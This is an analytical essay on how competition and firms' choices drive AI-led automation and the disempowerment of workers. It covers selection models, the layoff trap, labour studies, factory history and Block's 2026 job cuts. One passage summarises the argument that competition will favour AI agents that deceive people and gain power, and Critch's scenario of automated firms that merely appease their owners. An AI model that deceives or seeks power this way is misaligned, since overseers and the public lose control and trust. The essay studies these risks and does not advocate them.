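Jedlička compares technology to an open door to argue against determinism, but the comparison leaves out what might push people through. The political scientist Allan Dafoe said in a February 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens the door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". In his account, once one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group. Dafoe was directing frontier safety and governance at the AI developer Google DeepMind when he said this, but he had worked on the idea as an academic in the early 2010s, well before he joined the company, so he is unlikely to have invented it as an excuse for his employer.

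Dafoe wanted to explain why scholars of technology disagree so much. Those who study a single invention closely find people arguing and making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that nobody seems to steer. He compares the first group to scientists who know that wind and thrown stones make waves, and then learn that the sea is highest when the moon is overhead. They would be wrong to dismiss this just because nobody can yet explain how the moon pulls on water. Dafoe thinks competition is the missing explanation for long-run trends in technology.

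Dafoe's clearest example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for some 250 years over a society with samurai at the top. He says they gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This is probably overstated, since many farmers kept guns to protect their crops. Surrounded by sea, Japan could go its own way, but only as long as stronger countries left it alone. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to open Japan to trade. Within about fifteen years the old regime had fallen, and its successors set about learning Western industry as fast as they could.

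Japan is a good example of competition removing a choice, but an odd one of change without intent, because the US government sent Perry to force the country open. *Technological Change and the International System* provides more systematic evidence from two centuries of technology adoption by states. It finds that states adopt technology faster when power is less concentrated among them, and explains this by their leaders' fear of attack or coercion.

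Dafoe grants that military competition has declined a lot, and that it mostly works through anticipation. Aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel instead of building planes to see which ones crash, and a manager can similarly imagine losing to a rival and act before it happens. Anticipation makes competition much faster, but also hard to distinguish from belief. Dafoe concedes that someone could equally attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. A manager who automates for fear of a rival that doesn't exist is acting on a belief about competition, which may be wrong.

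### Outcomes that don't depend on who acts

In his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI researcher Andrew Critch describes what selection among companies might lead to. The essay is about processes that tend to reach the same end no matter who carries out the steps. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and if one wanders off, the others keep going and he hurries to catch up.

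In Critch's main story, several technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms trade with one another because they negotiate faster than people can, and eventually they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Workers leave with generous retirement packages, goods are cheap and plentiful, and regulators can't follow what is going on. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. In the end, the web uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water.

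Critch then changes the details but keeps the same ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks and regulators try to keep up, but some countries relax their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. These variations make the idea vivid, but they can't show that the process is robust, since Critch wrote all the endings himself.

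His story also doesn't show why companies would stop obeying their owners, since competition alone can explain only why they stop needing workers. A company that stayed loyal to its shareholders could automate everything, trade with the other automated companies and produce just as efficiently. The worst ending, in which everyone loses power, requires loyalty to put companies at a disadvantage, for instance because human supervision slows them down. Otherwise, competition could leave a small group of owners in charge.

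Like Dowding, Critch holds that accounts of the agents and of the process can both be true, much as chemistry and biology both describe the human body. Focusing on the agents suggests giving each company better goals, while focusing on the process suggests reducing the competitive pressure on all of them.

Selection might act on AI systems as well as on the companies that use them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition among corporations and militaries will produce AI agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. The argument requires only that AI systems vary and compete, and that some spread more than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on the same work, calls an AI selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of people. An AI that puts people out of work is selfish in this sense even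 if it has no concept of people.

In biology, "selfish" describes an effect, so the word can't show whether anyone intended that effect. The comparison with nature is also loose, because people decide which AI systems to build, buy and keep, which makes the process more like dog breeding than natural selection. But breeders who selected dogs only for their looks have produced some that can hardly breathe, and a company that selects AI agents for their earnings could similarly end up with deceptive ones.

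### How fast selection works

Some simple arithmetic shows how much competition could do if no firm ever changed its practice. Let x be the share of an industry's output that comes from automating firms, and suppose that these firms grow faster than the others by s a year. The ratio of their output to everyone else's, x/(1 − x), then grows at the rate s, which means that

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x).

The automating firms' share rises slowly at first, when there are few of them to grow. It rises fastest at one half, then slows when the other firms have little share left to lose. As the share grows from 5% to 95%, its ratio to the other firms' share goes from 1:19 to 19:1, which takes 2·ln(19)/s years, or about 5.9/s.

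| Growth advantage per year (s) | Years to go from 5% to 95% |
| --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 147 |
| 0.1 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 |

An advantage of 0.1 is large because it means growing ten percentage points a year faster than the competition for decades. To take over an industry in three years, automating firms would have to grow sevenfold relative to the others every year, or nineteenfold to do it in two. Start-ups sometimes grow that fast, but an established industry can't. So if automation spreads through an industry in two or three years, most of the change must come from managers altering what existing firms do, and very little from firms reluctant to automate going out of business.

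The same equation can include imitation. Suppose firms switch to automation at a rate m·x, so they switch faster when more of their competitors already have. The share then follows dx/dt = (s + m)·x(1 − x). If s is 0.1 and the whole change takes three years, m has to be about 1.86, and imitation accounts for 95% of the speed. *Special Issue Introduction*, a review of evolutionary theories of strategy and organisation, notes that theories with different logics make very different predictions. Growth and imitation are a good example, because a theory of growth alone predicts that automation will take decades rather than three years.

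Investors and boards could speed selection up, since investors can move money faster than a firm can build offices, and a board can replace a reluctant chief executive in a week. But these are decisions too, and the faster the change, the more people decided on it and can be asked why. The agentless framing is more convincing for slow change, which is what gradual disempowerment was originally about.

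### A trap for ten firms

Competition can also lead firms to a result that none of them wants. Imagine ten identical firms whose workers are also their customers. A firm that automates saves 10, but the workers it lays off spend 30 less, and all ten firms share the loss equally. The firm that automated therefore loses only 3 of the 30. These are the results for one firm, depending on what it does and what the others do:

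| | The other nine hold back | The other nine automate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm holds back | 0 | −27 |
| This firm automates | +7 | −20 |

Each firm is 7 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. So all ten automate, and each ends up 20 worse off than if none had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, build a fuller model on the same idea. When a firm automates a job, the industry loses demand of

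ℓ = λ(1 − η)w,

where w is the worker's wage, λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η is the share of the lost wage that new jobs or benefits replace. With N firms, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N. It gains from automating whenever the saving exceeds ℓ/N, but the firms as a group gain only if the saving exceeds ℓ. In the ten-firm example ℓ is 30 and the saving is 10, so the trap needs at least four firms. With three, each would bear 10 of the lost demand and have nothing to gain. A monopolist would bear all 30 and leave its workers where they are.

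In most of the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last, so firms stop partway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income in the industry, and benefits or new jobs replace 30% of lost wages. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would maximize their joint profits. These figures are illustrative, so they are no reason to expect the excess to be that large in practice.

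The firms in the model foresee everything but aren't helped by it, which is a problem for the argument that companies are aggrandizers because they know what automation does to people. A firm can know these effects, regret them and even lose money from automation, yet still do better by automating than by holding back. However, holding back costs the firm in the example only 7, so it could have done so unless it was close to bankruptcy. The trap therefore explains why a firm would automate but doesn't show that it had to.

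Several popular remedies do not remove the incentive to automate. A universal basic income gives people more to spend, but each firm still saves 10 and loses 3 by automating. A tax on profits takes the same proportion whether or not the firm automates, so automating remains more profitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it imposes on other firms, which would be 27 in the example. The revenue could pay for retraining, and if displaced workers then found better jobs, the tax could fall.

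The firms could also agree to hold back, but each would gain 7 by breaking the agreement, and rivals can't easily observe how much a firm automates. Not every firm would have to join. If four of the ten could bind themselves, they would do better to hold back even if the other six automated, because a member that automated would save 10 but cost the group 12. Members would lose 18 each instead of 20, while the six outsiders would lose only 8 each, which makes it tempting to stay out. So a partial agreement can be worth having, as Lukes's point about acting together would suggest, but the firms need some way to enforce it.

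In the model, everyone loses only if AI is just somewhat cheaper than people. Laid-off workers can't cut their spending by more than their wages, so a demand loss of 30 means a wage of at least 30. A saving of 10 then means that AI costs at least two thirds as much as a worker. If AI becomes much cheaper, the saving can exceed the lost demand, and owners as a group gain from automating. If it is also easy to install, they do best by automating everything. The workers still lose, but competition no longer leads the owners to a result that hurts them too, so it becomes harder to believe that they regret it.

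Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas put more weight on a different kind of progress, in which AI produces more per task than a person. Each firm then automates, hoping to take customers from its rivals. Because every firm does this, none gains customers, and the excess automation grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that lower prices would also let people buy more, so better AI needn't make society poorer overall.

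The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax this assumption, the excess automation shrinks but usually doesn't disappear. They expect the trap to be worst in industries with many small competitors, not among the dominant technology companies. Mass layoffs together with falling profits would be the main sign of the trap, but they write that too few workers have been displaced so far to test this.

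### What studies of firms have found

The best evidence of selection among automating firms comes from industrial robots. Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturers, 598 of which adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. These were large firms, accounting for about a fifth of manufacturing employment. Compared with other firms, their value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other inputs) grew by about 20% over the five years. They also took on more workers, although a smaller share of their value added went to labour.

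When the share of an industry's sales held by robot adopters was ten percentage points higher, firms without robots employed about 2.5% fewer people. Employment across the industry also fell, even though the adopters were hiring. This is the pattern we would expect from competitive selection, but firms that adopt robots may have been more ambitious or better managed to begin with, so the robots may not explain all of it.

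The French figures also show that selection can be slow. Robot adopters' 20% extra growth over five years is an advantage of about 4% a year. At that rate, they would need almost 150 years to go from 5% of an industry to 95%.

AI has spread much faster than that. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms were using AI, but more than 80% reported that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. If most firms noticed no difference, AI can't have spread to most of them because its users outgrew everyone else. Managers must have adopted it because others had, or because they expected to benefit from it later. However, using AI is much less drastic than replacing people with it, and AI systems have become far more capable since the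 survey period.

There is also evidence that firms need fewer people. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, followed about 285,000 American firms. From 2023, those that adopted generative AI began to employ fewer junior staff relative to firms that didn't, mainly because they hired fewer. Hiring fewer people is a change within a continuing firm. Neither this study nor the executive survey measured what happened to the adopters' competitors, so neither can show the kind of selection found in France.

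Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas quote a prediction by its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, that most companies would reach the same conclusion "within the next year". If he is even roughly right, companies would follow Block's example long before Block could drive them out of business.

### The tomato harvester

An older case shows how a machine can shift power without anyone planning it. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner discussed a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California had been developing since the late 1940s. The machine cuts the whole plant and shakes the tomatoes loose. Ordinary tomatoes were too fragile for this, so breeders developed tougher ones, which didn't taste as good.

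The tomato harvester lowered costs by several dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, while the total harvest grew. By the late 1970s the machines had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Farmworkers' lawyers sued the university for spending public money on research that helped a few private interests.

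Winner contrasts the harvester with the low bridges Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways. Critics accused Moses of choosing the height to keep out buses, and so the poor and Black New Yorkers who relied on them to reach the beach. Historians dispute the story, but if it is true, Moses used the bridges to exclude people. Winner saw no such plot behind the harvester. Scientists, growers and food companies had worked together for years on what each considered progress, and the benefits kept going to those who already had the most land and money.

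Politics as well as cost influenced growers' adoption of the harvester. In 1964 the United States ended the Bracero programme, which had brought Mexican farmworkers to California, and growers who had relied on them switched to machines within a few years. That decision helped determine when the machine became worth buying, and public funding helped shape its design. The university could have worked on a machine for small farms instead. Its researchers had discretion, and their work weakened the position of farmworkers and small growers, but the researchers would fail the four-part test because they weren't trying to gain control over either group. They might still bear what Hayward and Lukes call political responsibility.

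### Where competition loosens its grip

Selection only requires a firm to do better than its actual competitors, which may not be hard. Alchian compares it to a race in which the fastest runner wins even if everybody is loafing. If every bank keeps human loan officers, no bank is at a disadvantage for doing so. A firm also needs only some profit to survive, not the highest possible profit, so a very profitable company can keep an expensive practice for years. If it drops the practice anyway, its competitors haven't forced it to.

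Competitive pressure is weaker still when a firm has few rivals. A monopolist can't lose customers to a rival, and in the layoff trap it has good reason to limit layoffs. But its customers also can't punish it by leaving, which removes one check on its power. The firms that can most easily keep their workers without going under may therefore also have the most opportunity to act as aggrandizers.

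A rule that applies to all competitors can take away the advantage of ignoring people. If the law requires a person to review every refused loan, a bank that employs reviewers is at no disadvantage to other banks, which must do the same. But the rule may not bind competitors in other countries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that a country that taxed automation might also have to charge for it at the border, as some carbon policies do. Regulation can also speed up selection, because rules that make employing people more expensive give firms another reason to use AI, even if those rules are good for employees.

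Falling wages also slow automation. As firms automate, displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, so wages drop and firms save less by using AI. But in the layoff model, this stops automation altogether only when human labor costs almost as little as the machines. People would then keep their jobs but lose most of their income, so falling wages would be a poor way to preserve their influence.

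### When competition rewards the pursuit of power

Competition selects among firms' motives when those motives affect what the firms do. Imagine two kinds of delivery company that are equally good at delivering parcels. One has no further ambitions. The other also wants to be free of restraint, so it lobbies against limits on working hours, buys small rivals and arranges its depots so that a strike at one of them stops nothing. Suppose this gives it a growth advantage of 0.1 a year. By the formula above, the ambitious kind would grow from 5% of the market to half of it in about 29 years, without anyone having designed a market full of aggrandizers.

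Pursuing power can also be a handicap. A founder who buys other companies at a loss because he likes running an empire will tend to lose ground to competitors. Selection favours those who seek control only if control is profitable, which depends partly on the checks on it. Where courts reliably strike down anticompetitive deals, a firm that spends its money on them will fall behind one that improves its product.

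Politics can work the same way. If presidents who leave hostile journalists and legislators alone tend not to last, those who last will more often be aggrandizers. Ecuador may be an example, since Rafael Correa's three elected predecessors all lost office early, though three presidents are too few to establish a pattern. Such selection would help explain why Ecuador ended up with a president like Correa, but he would still have intended to weaken the press and the legislature.

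## How much choice firms have when they automate

A profitable company that replaces its staff when no competitor forces it to may do so to raise its profits, or to get workers who are less able to refuse what it asks. Economists and historians argued over these motives long before AI, often using the first factories as their test case.

### Why work moved into factories

Before factories, merchants in much of Europe used the putting-out system. They gave raw materials to families who spun or wove at home, then collected the finished goods. In *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974), the economist Stephen Marglin said he thought factories replaced this system because owners wanted control, rather than because factories had better machines, which was the usual explanation. A weaver at home decided when to start and how hard to work, and could secretly keep some of the yarn. In a factory, the owner could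 watch him. Berg (1988), in *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, quotes Marglin's claim that supervision "could and did reduce costs without being technologically superior".

Suppose a weaver makes ten yards of cloth at home in a forty-hour week. In a factory he makes fifteen yards in a sixty-hour week, for slightly more pay. He weaves no faster, so the factory is no more efficient, but each yard costs the owner less in wages, which gives the owner a financial reason to want control over the work. Marglin (1984), in *Knowledge and Power*, made the same argument about splitting work into small tasks. He thought this practice owed more to the control it gave capitalists than to any efficiency gains shared by the whole population.

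The economist Paul Samuelson had already raised a difficulty for views like Marglin's. In a perfectly competitive market it doesn't matter who hires whom, so workers who disliked their boss could have rented the equipment and kept the profit. Berg's partial answer, which Marglin left out, is that merchants advanced money to the families who worked for them, and a weaver in debt to one merchant couldn't easily sell his cloth to another.

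The historian David Landes replied to Marglin in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986). He agreed that owners wanted control over the work, but thought this wasn't enough to displace cottage production, which was so cheap that only powered machines could beat it. He also thought that dividing up the work saved owners money, because they could give the easy steps to cheaper workers. Berg quotes an eighteenth-century description of button-making in Birmingham that supports this second point. A man paid 14 to 18 pence a day could stamp at least twice as many buttons if a child paid a penny or two put each one in place for him.

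Berg thinks both men made the story too simple, and her best example is the water frame, a spinning machine that Richard Arkwright patented in 1769. The original was small and had a handle, and a replica in London's Science Museum spins well. Families could have used it at home, although Landes held that it ran on external power from the start and belonged in factories. But the patent holders sold licences only for units of a thousand spindles, which made economic sense only in a water-powered mill. R.L. Hills, a historian whom Berg quotes, suspects that Arkwright himself insisted on this rule because cottagers would have copied the machine and he would have lost control of his patent.

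If Hills is right, a wish for control led to something that later looked technically necessary. However, Arkwright seems to have wanted to control imitators, not spinners, who lost the chance to own the machine as a side effect. Efficiency alone also doesn't explain the spread of the jenny, the other major spinning machine of the time. On the eve of the French Revolution, England had about 20,000 jennies and France had fewer than 900, although the French could see how well it worked.

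Berg concludes that industries did not all move to the factory in the same way, and that almost any mixture of machines, hand work, workshops and cottages could be profitable in the right conditions. Labour supply was one of those conditions, and where workers were scarce they kept their bargaining power, even under the putting-out system. An owner who could have made money in several ways can't claim that the market forced him to choose one of them.

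### Two ways to automate a lathe

After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts to shape. Traditionally, a machinist guided the cutting with cranks and levers. In 1946 and 1947 General Electric developed record-playback, in which a machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements on tape and then repeated them. From 1949 the US Air Force and MIT developed numerical control, in which the instructions came from a mathematical description of the part that someone in an office could write without ever having cut metal.

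Industry adopted numerical control over record-playback. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers preferred numerical control because record-playback left the skill, and so the bargaining power, with machinists, and that technical merit alone did not explain the choice. A reference article from EBSCO also says that record-playback made machinists more valuable, and that this "may have contributed" to managers' dissatisfaction with it. The preference is harder to explain as a way to save money because, according to lecture notes on Noble's essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, early numerical control performed poorly and was too expensive for small firms, and the military spent $62 million on its development alone.

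The military's money also weakens the argument about motive, because a manufacturer that bought an expensive machine with the Air Force's help wasn't necessarily paying extra to get rid of its machinists. The Air Force had an engineering reason for its preference too. Modern aircraft needed curved parts that even a good machinist struggled to cut by hand, and record-playback could only repeat movements that someone had already made. But that reason doesn't apply to the many simpler parts that record-playback could have handled.

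Noble's book had what the Society for the History of Technology calls a "distinctly polarized reception". James Fallows, who reviewed the book, admired the history but found its wider conclusions overstated. In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, he and B. Kuttner, who ran a toolmaking company in Michigan, doubted that numerical control generally made workers less skilled. Kuttner wrote that aerospace plants, where one group wrote the programs and another cut the metal, accounted for fewer than 10% of installations. Most of the machines were in small shops, where he thought they made the work more skilled.

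Kuttner's letter is good evidence of what the machines did, but weaker evidence of what managers wanted from them in the 1950s. Managers could have bought the machines to weaken the machinists and then found that they still needed people who understood metal. Such managers would meet the four-part test's condition on aim but not its condition on gain. To tell whether they had that aim, we would need to know what they chose when both methods could make the part and nobody else was paying.

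### Why well-paid jobs attract machines

A firm can profit from taking away workers' bargaining power without caring about power. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) explain how in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*. Some workers earn more than they could get elsewhere, and economists call the difference a rent. It may come from union bargaining, licensing rules, custom, or an employer paying extra so that people work hard without constant supervision. The definition excludes higher pay for rare skills or dangerous work.

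Suppose a worker could earn w in another job, and her present job pays μ times as much. If a machine can do her work at a cost of c, the firm saves money whenever c is less than μw. But the economy as a whole gains only if c is less than w, because w is roughly what her work would be worth in the other job. So when c is between w and μw, the firm profits from automating her work even though this makes the economy poorer.

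For example, take a worker who earns $135 a day and could earn $100 elsewhere. These are the daily results of replacing her with machines that do the same work at different costs:

| Machine's daily cost | Firm | Worker | Economy as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $94.50 | +$40.50 | −$35 | +$5.50 |
| $120 | +$15 | −$35 | −$20 |
| $140 | −$5 | −$35 | −$40 |

A profit-seeking firm would buy either of the first two machines. It would not buy the second if the worker earned only $100, so high rents lead firms to automate even when the machines are mediocre. In the first row, $35 of the firm's $40.50 gain is money that used to go to the worker, and the other $5.50 comes from better production.

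To find out whether this happened, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the American workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and immigrant status, and estimated how much of its work each group lost to machines between 1980 and 2016. They started with the fall in labour's share of income in 49 industries and counted only the part that went with the spread of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery. They assigned more of that loss to groups that did more routine work.

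They then compared wage losses within each group. The lowest-paid members have no rents to lose, so automation should hurt them only by reducing demand for the whole group. Better-paid members can lose their rents as well. For every extra ten percentage points of work that a group lost to machines, wages fell by about 16% in the lower part of the group but by 25% to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, wages fell about as much as at the bottom, which would make sense if machines couldn't yet do some of the best-paid jobs.

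A second method supports the first. Acemoglu and Restrepo identified high-rent jobs by signs such as low quit rates or large pay losses after layoffs. Groups more exposed to automation had moved further out of these jobs. The pattern held after an adjustment for unpleasant work, based on a 1977 survey of working conditions, although the adjustment lowered the first method's estimate of the rent in automated jobs from 37% to 28%.

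Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. They attribute 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980 to automation, and about a fifth of that to the loss of this extra pay, or rent. Cheaper production raised productivity by 3% over the whole period, but lost rents cancelled 60% to 90% of this, leaving a net gain of 0.3% to 1.3%. In the first row of the table, which uses their typical values of a 35% rent and a 30% cost saving, the worker's loss cancels 86% of the gain.

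These estimates assume that machines took over only routine work, which is much less plausible for AI than for the machines of 1980 to 2016. The model also treats rents as fixed, or at least slow to adjust. If workers could quickly accept lower pay when a machine threatened their jobs, firms would have less reason to buy mediocre machines.

The study explains Acemoglu's observation that businesses sometimes automate when productivity barely improves. In his Prospect essay, this looked like a possible sign that firms wanted control, but in the study's model it follows from cost-cutting alone. The firms in the model would replace a licensed worker as readily as a union member if the two cost the same. They pursue profit, but less innocently than a baker who earns it by making better bread, because most of their profit comes from workers' pay and only a little from higher productivity. A firm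 that bought the $140 machine would be different, because it would be giving up money to have a machine instead of a person.

### Block's 4,000 jobs

On 26 February 2026, Jack Dorsey announced that Block would cut more than 4,000 jobs, about 40% of the total. He didn't claim the cuts were necessary. "We're not making this decision because we're in trouble," he wrote (Peters 2026, *Jack Dorsey's Block cuts nearly half of its staff in AI gamble*). Gross profit had risen 24% to $2.87 billion (SiliconANGLE 2026), and executives described the year as one of the strongest in the company's history (Payment Expert 2026, *AI made us do it*).

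Dorsey's main reason for the cuts was that AI tools, together with "smaller and flatter teams", allowed a new way of working (quoted in Fortune, 2026). He wrote in his letter to shareholders that such tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026, Associated Press). The company also presented the cuts as a way to raise performance standards and simplify the organisation (SiliconANGLE), aims that a company can pursue without AI.

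Block used AI tools, had invested heavily in them, and had built one of its own, called Goose. But that doesn't show that AI could do the work of 4,000 people. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey's Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) described the cut as a bet, and Peters similarly called it a gamble. Bloomberg also reported that Block had been restructuring since 2024, while its share price lagged, and had already cut jobs repeatedly.

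Less than three weeks before the announcement, *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported a much smaller reduction. AI tools are unlikely to have improved enough in that time to quadruple the number of jobs Block could do without. Either managers were already preparing the larger cut, or they changed their minds about how far to go. Block may also have been overstaffed, since its headcount more than tripled between 2019 and 2023, according to figures cited by Parameter, a financial news site.

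Block's shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next morning, Kurtenbach reported. Block announced the cuts alongside good financial results, so the cuts may not explain the whole rise, though in SiliconANGLE's view investors were paying more attention to the cuts than to the results. Such a rise gives other chief executives a reason to make similar cuts, as Dorsey predicted they would, whether or not the AI works.

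Block clearly had discretion under the four-part test. A chief executive can lose his job or bonus over a lagging share price, but Block's profits were growing, so it wasn't about to go out of business. It could have kept the staff, let numbers fall as people left, or cut only the 10% that Bloomberg had reported. The evidence about its aim is much weaker. Flatter teams have fewer middle managers who might delay or question orders from the top, but they can also leave junior staff with more decisions of their own. Dorsey's public statements are consistent with either result.

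### AI as a forecast and as an excuse

A firm can cut jobs because AI already does the work, because its managers expect AI to do it soon, or because AI is a good excuse for cuts they wanted anyway. The firm's degree of choice differs between these cases. If a rival has a working system and lower prices, the firm may have little choice. A firm acting on a forecast has more, since no rival has yet shown that the staff are unnecessary. It can argue that if it waits for a rival to show this, it will be too late to catch up, though that rival may never appear. Dorsey said that most companies were "late", not that Block was early, which fits this argument.

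AI is an attractive excuse for job cuts because it lets a chief executive present them as a strategy instead of admitting that the company hired too many people during the pandemic. The four-country survey of executives gives some reason for suspicion, since most had seen no effect from AI on employment or productivity. Dorsey's explanation could still be true, because Block may have been ahead of most companies.

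The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributes the decline in office jobs in finance, information and professional services to a mixture of past over-hiring, streamlining and automation, including AI. Some companies give reasons other than AI for their job cuts. Amazon said it was cutting 16,000 corporate jobs to remove layers of bureaucracy, according to QOSHE's *White-collar payrolls have now contracted for 31 straight months* (2026).

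If managers are only using AI as an excuse for layoffs, critics of the agentless framing are right that managers are hiding a choice behind technology. But in that case AI didn't replace the workers, so the layoffs are poor evidence for gradual disempowerment. The excuse also doesn't show that managers were trying to gain power, since they may be hiding something more ordinary, such as an embarrassing hiring spree.

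Some firms may be profiting from AI without dismissing anyone. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people used Anthropic's AI model Claude. In the occupations with the most AI use, real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023, but employment showed no detectable change. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms keep the gains from AI by holding down pay. An employee has little leverage to ask for a raise if both employee and employer know that AI could soon do the job.

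The study's other results are a reason for some caution. The estimated decline for service workers was 24.3%, while there was no significant effect on top earners. A drop that large in so short a time, among people who mostly don't work at computers, may have causes other than AI. The losses also fell more heavily on the low-paid, whereas in Acemoglu and Restrepo's study the losses from automation were greatest in the upper-middle of each group. The two studies cover different periods and technologies, so both could be right.

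### Jobs that nobody fills

Unlike at Block, most of the change in office employment has come from firms hiring fewer people. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the American labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to their report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

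The smaller number is more reliable, because the 1.5 million depends on how long the old trend would have continued. The researchers name AI only as a possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. In the report's subtitle, the Burning Glass Institute goes further and offers to explain "how AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". Job advertisements provide some support for this. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, but in the economy as a whole it had hardly changed. This suggests that AI is a cause but doesn't prove it, since those industries may also have over-hired the most.

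Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's main partners. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the findings, because attributing missing jobs to AI makes AI look capable but also encourages regulation.

A company can shrink a great deal without dismissing anyone. Suppose a firm has 1,000 analysts, 12% of whom leave each year, and normally hires 120 to replace them. If it starts hiring 60 a year instead, it will have about 764 analysts after five years and will eventually settle at 500. No employee has lost a job to strike over. American law requires sixty days' notice of many mass layoffs, but a company doesn't have to give notice that it won't be advertising a job. The graduates who would have been hired have no way of knowing it.

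When a firm hires 60 people instead of 120, the reduction still results from people's decisions. In one firm, a finance director may halve the graduate intake on purpose. In another, forty team leaders may each find that they can manage without replacing the person who just left, and the total may surprise everyone. A regulator or journalist could ask about the finance director's plan, but nobody planned the total in the second firm. The second case is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe.

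The missing jobs also affect people who are employed. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy: "Tighter job markets give workers options." Conversely, workers who can't find another job are less able to refuse unpaid overtime or report a safety problem. When thousands of firms hire a little less, every employer gains some power over its staff, including employers that haven't automated anything. This can happen without any firm intending it, and no firm could cause it alone.

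### The automating firm on the four-part test

How much choice a firm has about automating depends mostly on its profits. A call-centre contractor that wins work by being a few cents cheaper than its rivals may have almost no choice once those rivals start using AI, while Block had a lot. Firms in between can often choose how fast to automate even when they can't choose whether to, and the speed matters to people who have to find other work.

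Replacing workers can weaken a check even if no law changes, because a right to strike gives workers little power once the firm doesn't need them. This answers the question that the Hungary case left open, at least for workers who had some power to refuse. A firm that replaces half its engineers has fewer people who could stop work, leak a document or decline to build something. Hiring ten fewer graduates at one firm hardly weakens the check, but the same decision across a whole economy does.

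Most cases against automating firms fail on the condition about aim. Cutting labour costs doesn't count as seeking control, even when those costs are high because workers bargained well. But a firm that uses the threat of AI to make its remaining staff accept lower pay does have the aim, because it relies on their weakness to profit. The employers in Kasy's example, who use AI to screen out likely union members, also have the aim, and if their screening works they meet all four conditions.

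If a worker offered to take a pay cut, the firm's response would help reveal why it is automating. Suppose the worker who earns $135 a day learns that the firm is about to buy the $120 machine, and offers to do the job for $115. A firm that only wants to save money should accept. If it buys the machine anyway, it may doubt that she'll keep to the bargain, or expect the machine to get cheaper. If it has no such reason, it is paying an extra $5 a day to avoid depending on her, as we would expect an aggrandizer to do.

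A firm that replaces its staff with AI gains control over the work, because it no longer has employees who could join a union or resign in protest. But it then depends on the software's supplier. If the supplier raises its prices, changes the model or withdraws it, a firm that has dismissed the people who knew how to do the work can't easily refuse the new terms. Some of the power that workers lose may therefore end up with an AI developer rather than their employer.

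## What AI developers seek and whether rivals would replace them

AI developers could gain power over their customers without seeking it. But some have said their purpose is to build machines that can do people's jobs, which goes further than wanting lower costs.

### Replacing labour as a stated goal

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company chose to define AGI by paid work rather than by scientific discoveries or by how well it helps people think. If it succeeds, nearly every employer will have an alternative to its staff. OpenAI doesn't urge employers in the charter to use that alternative, and its stated mission is for AGI to benefit everyone, but its definition shows that it could foresee workers being replaced.

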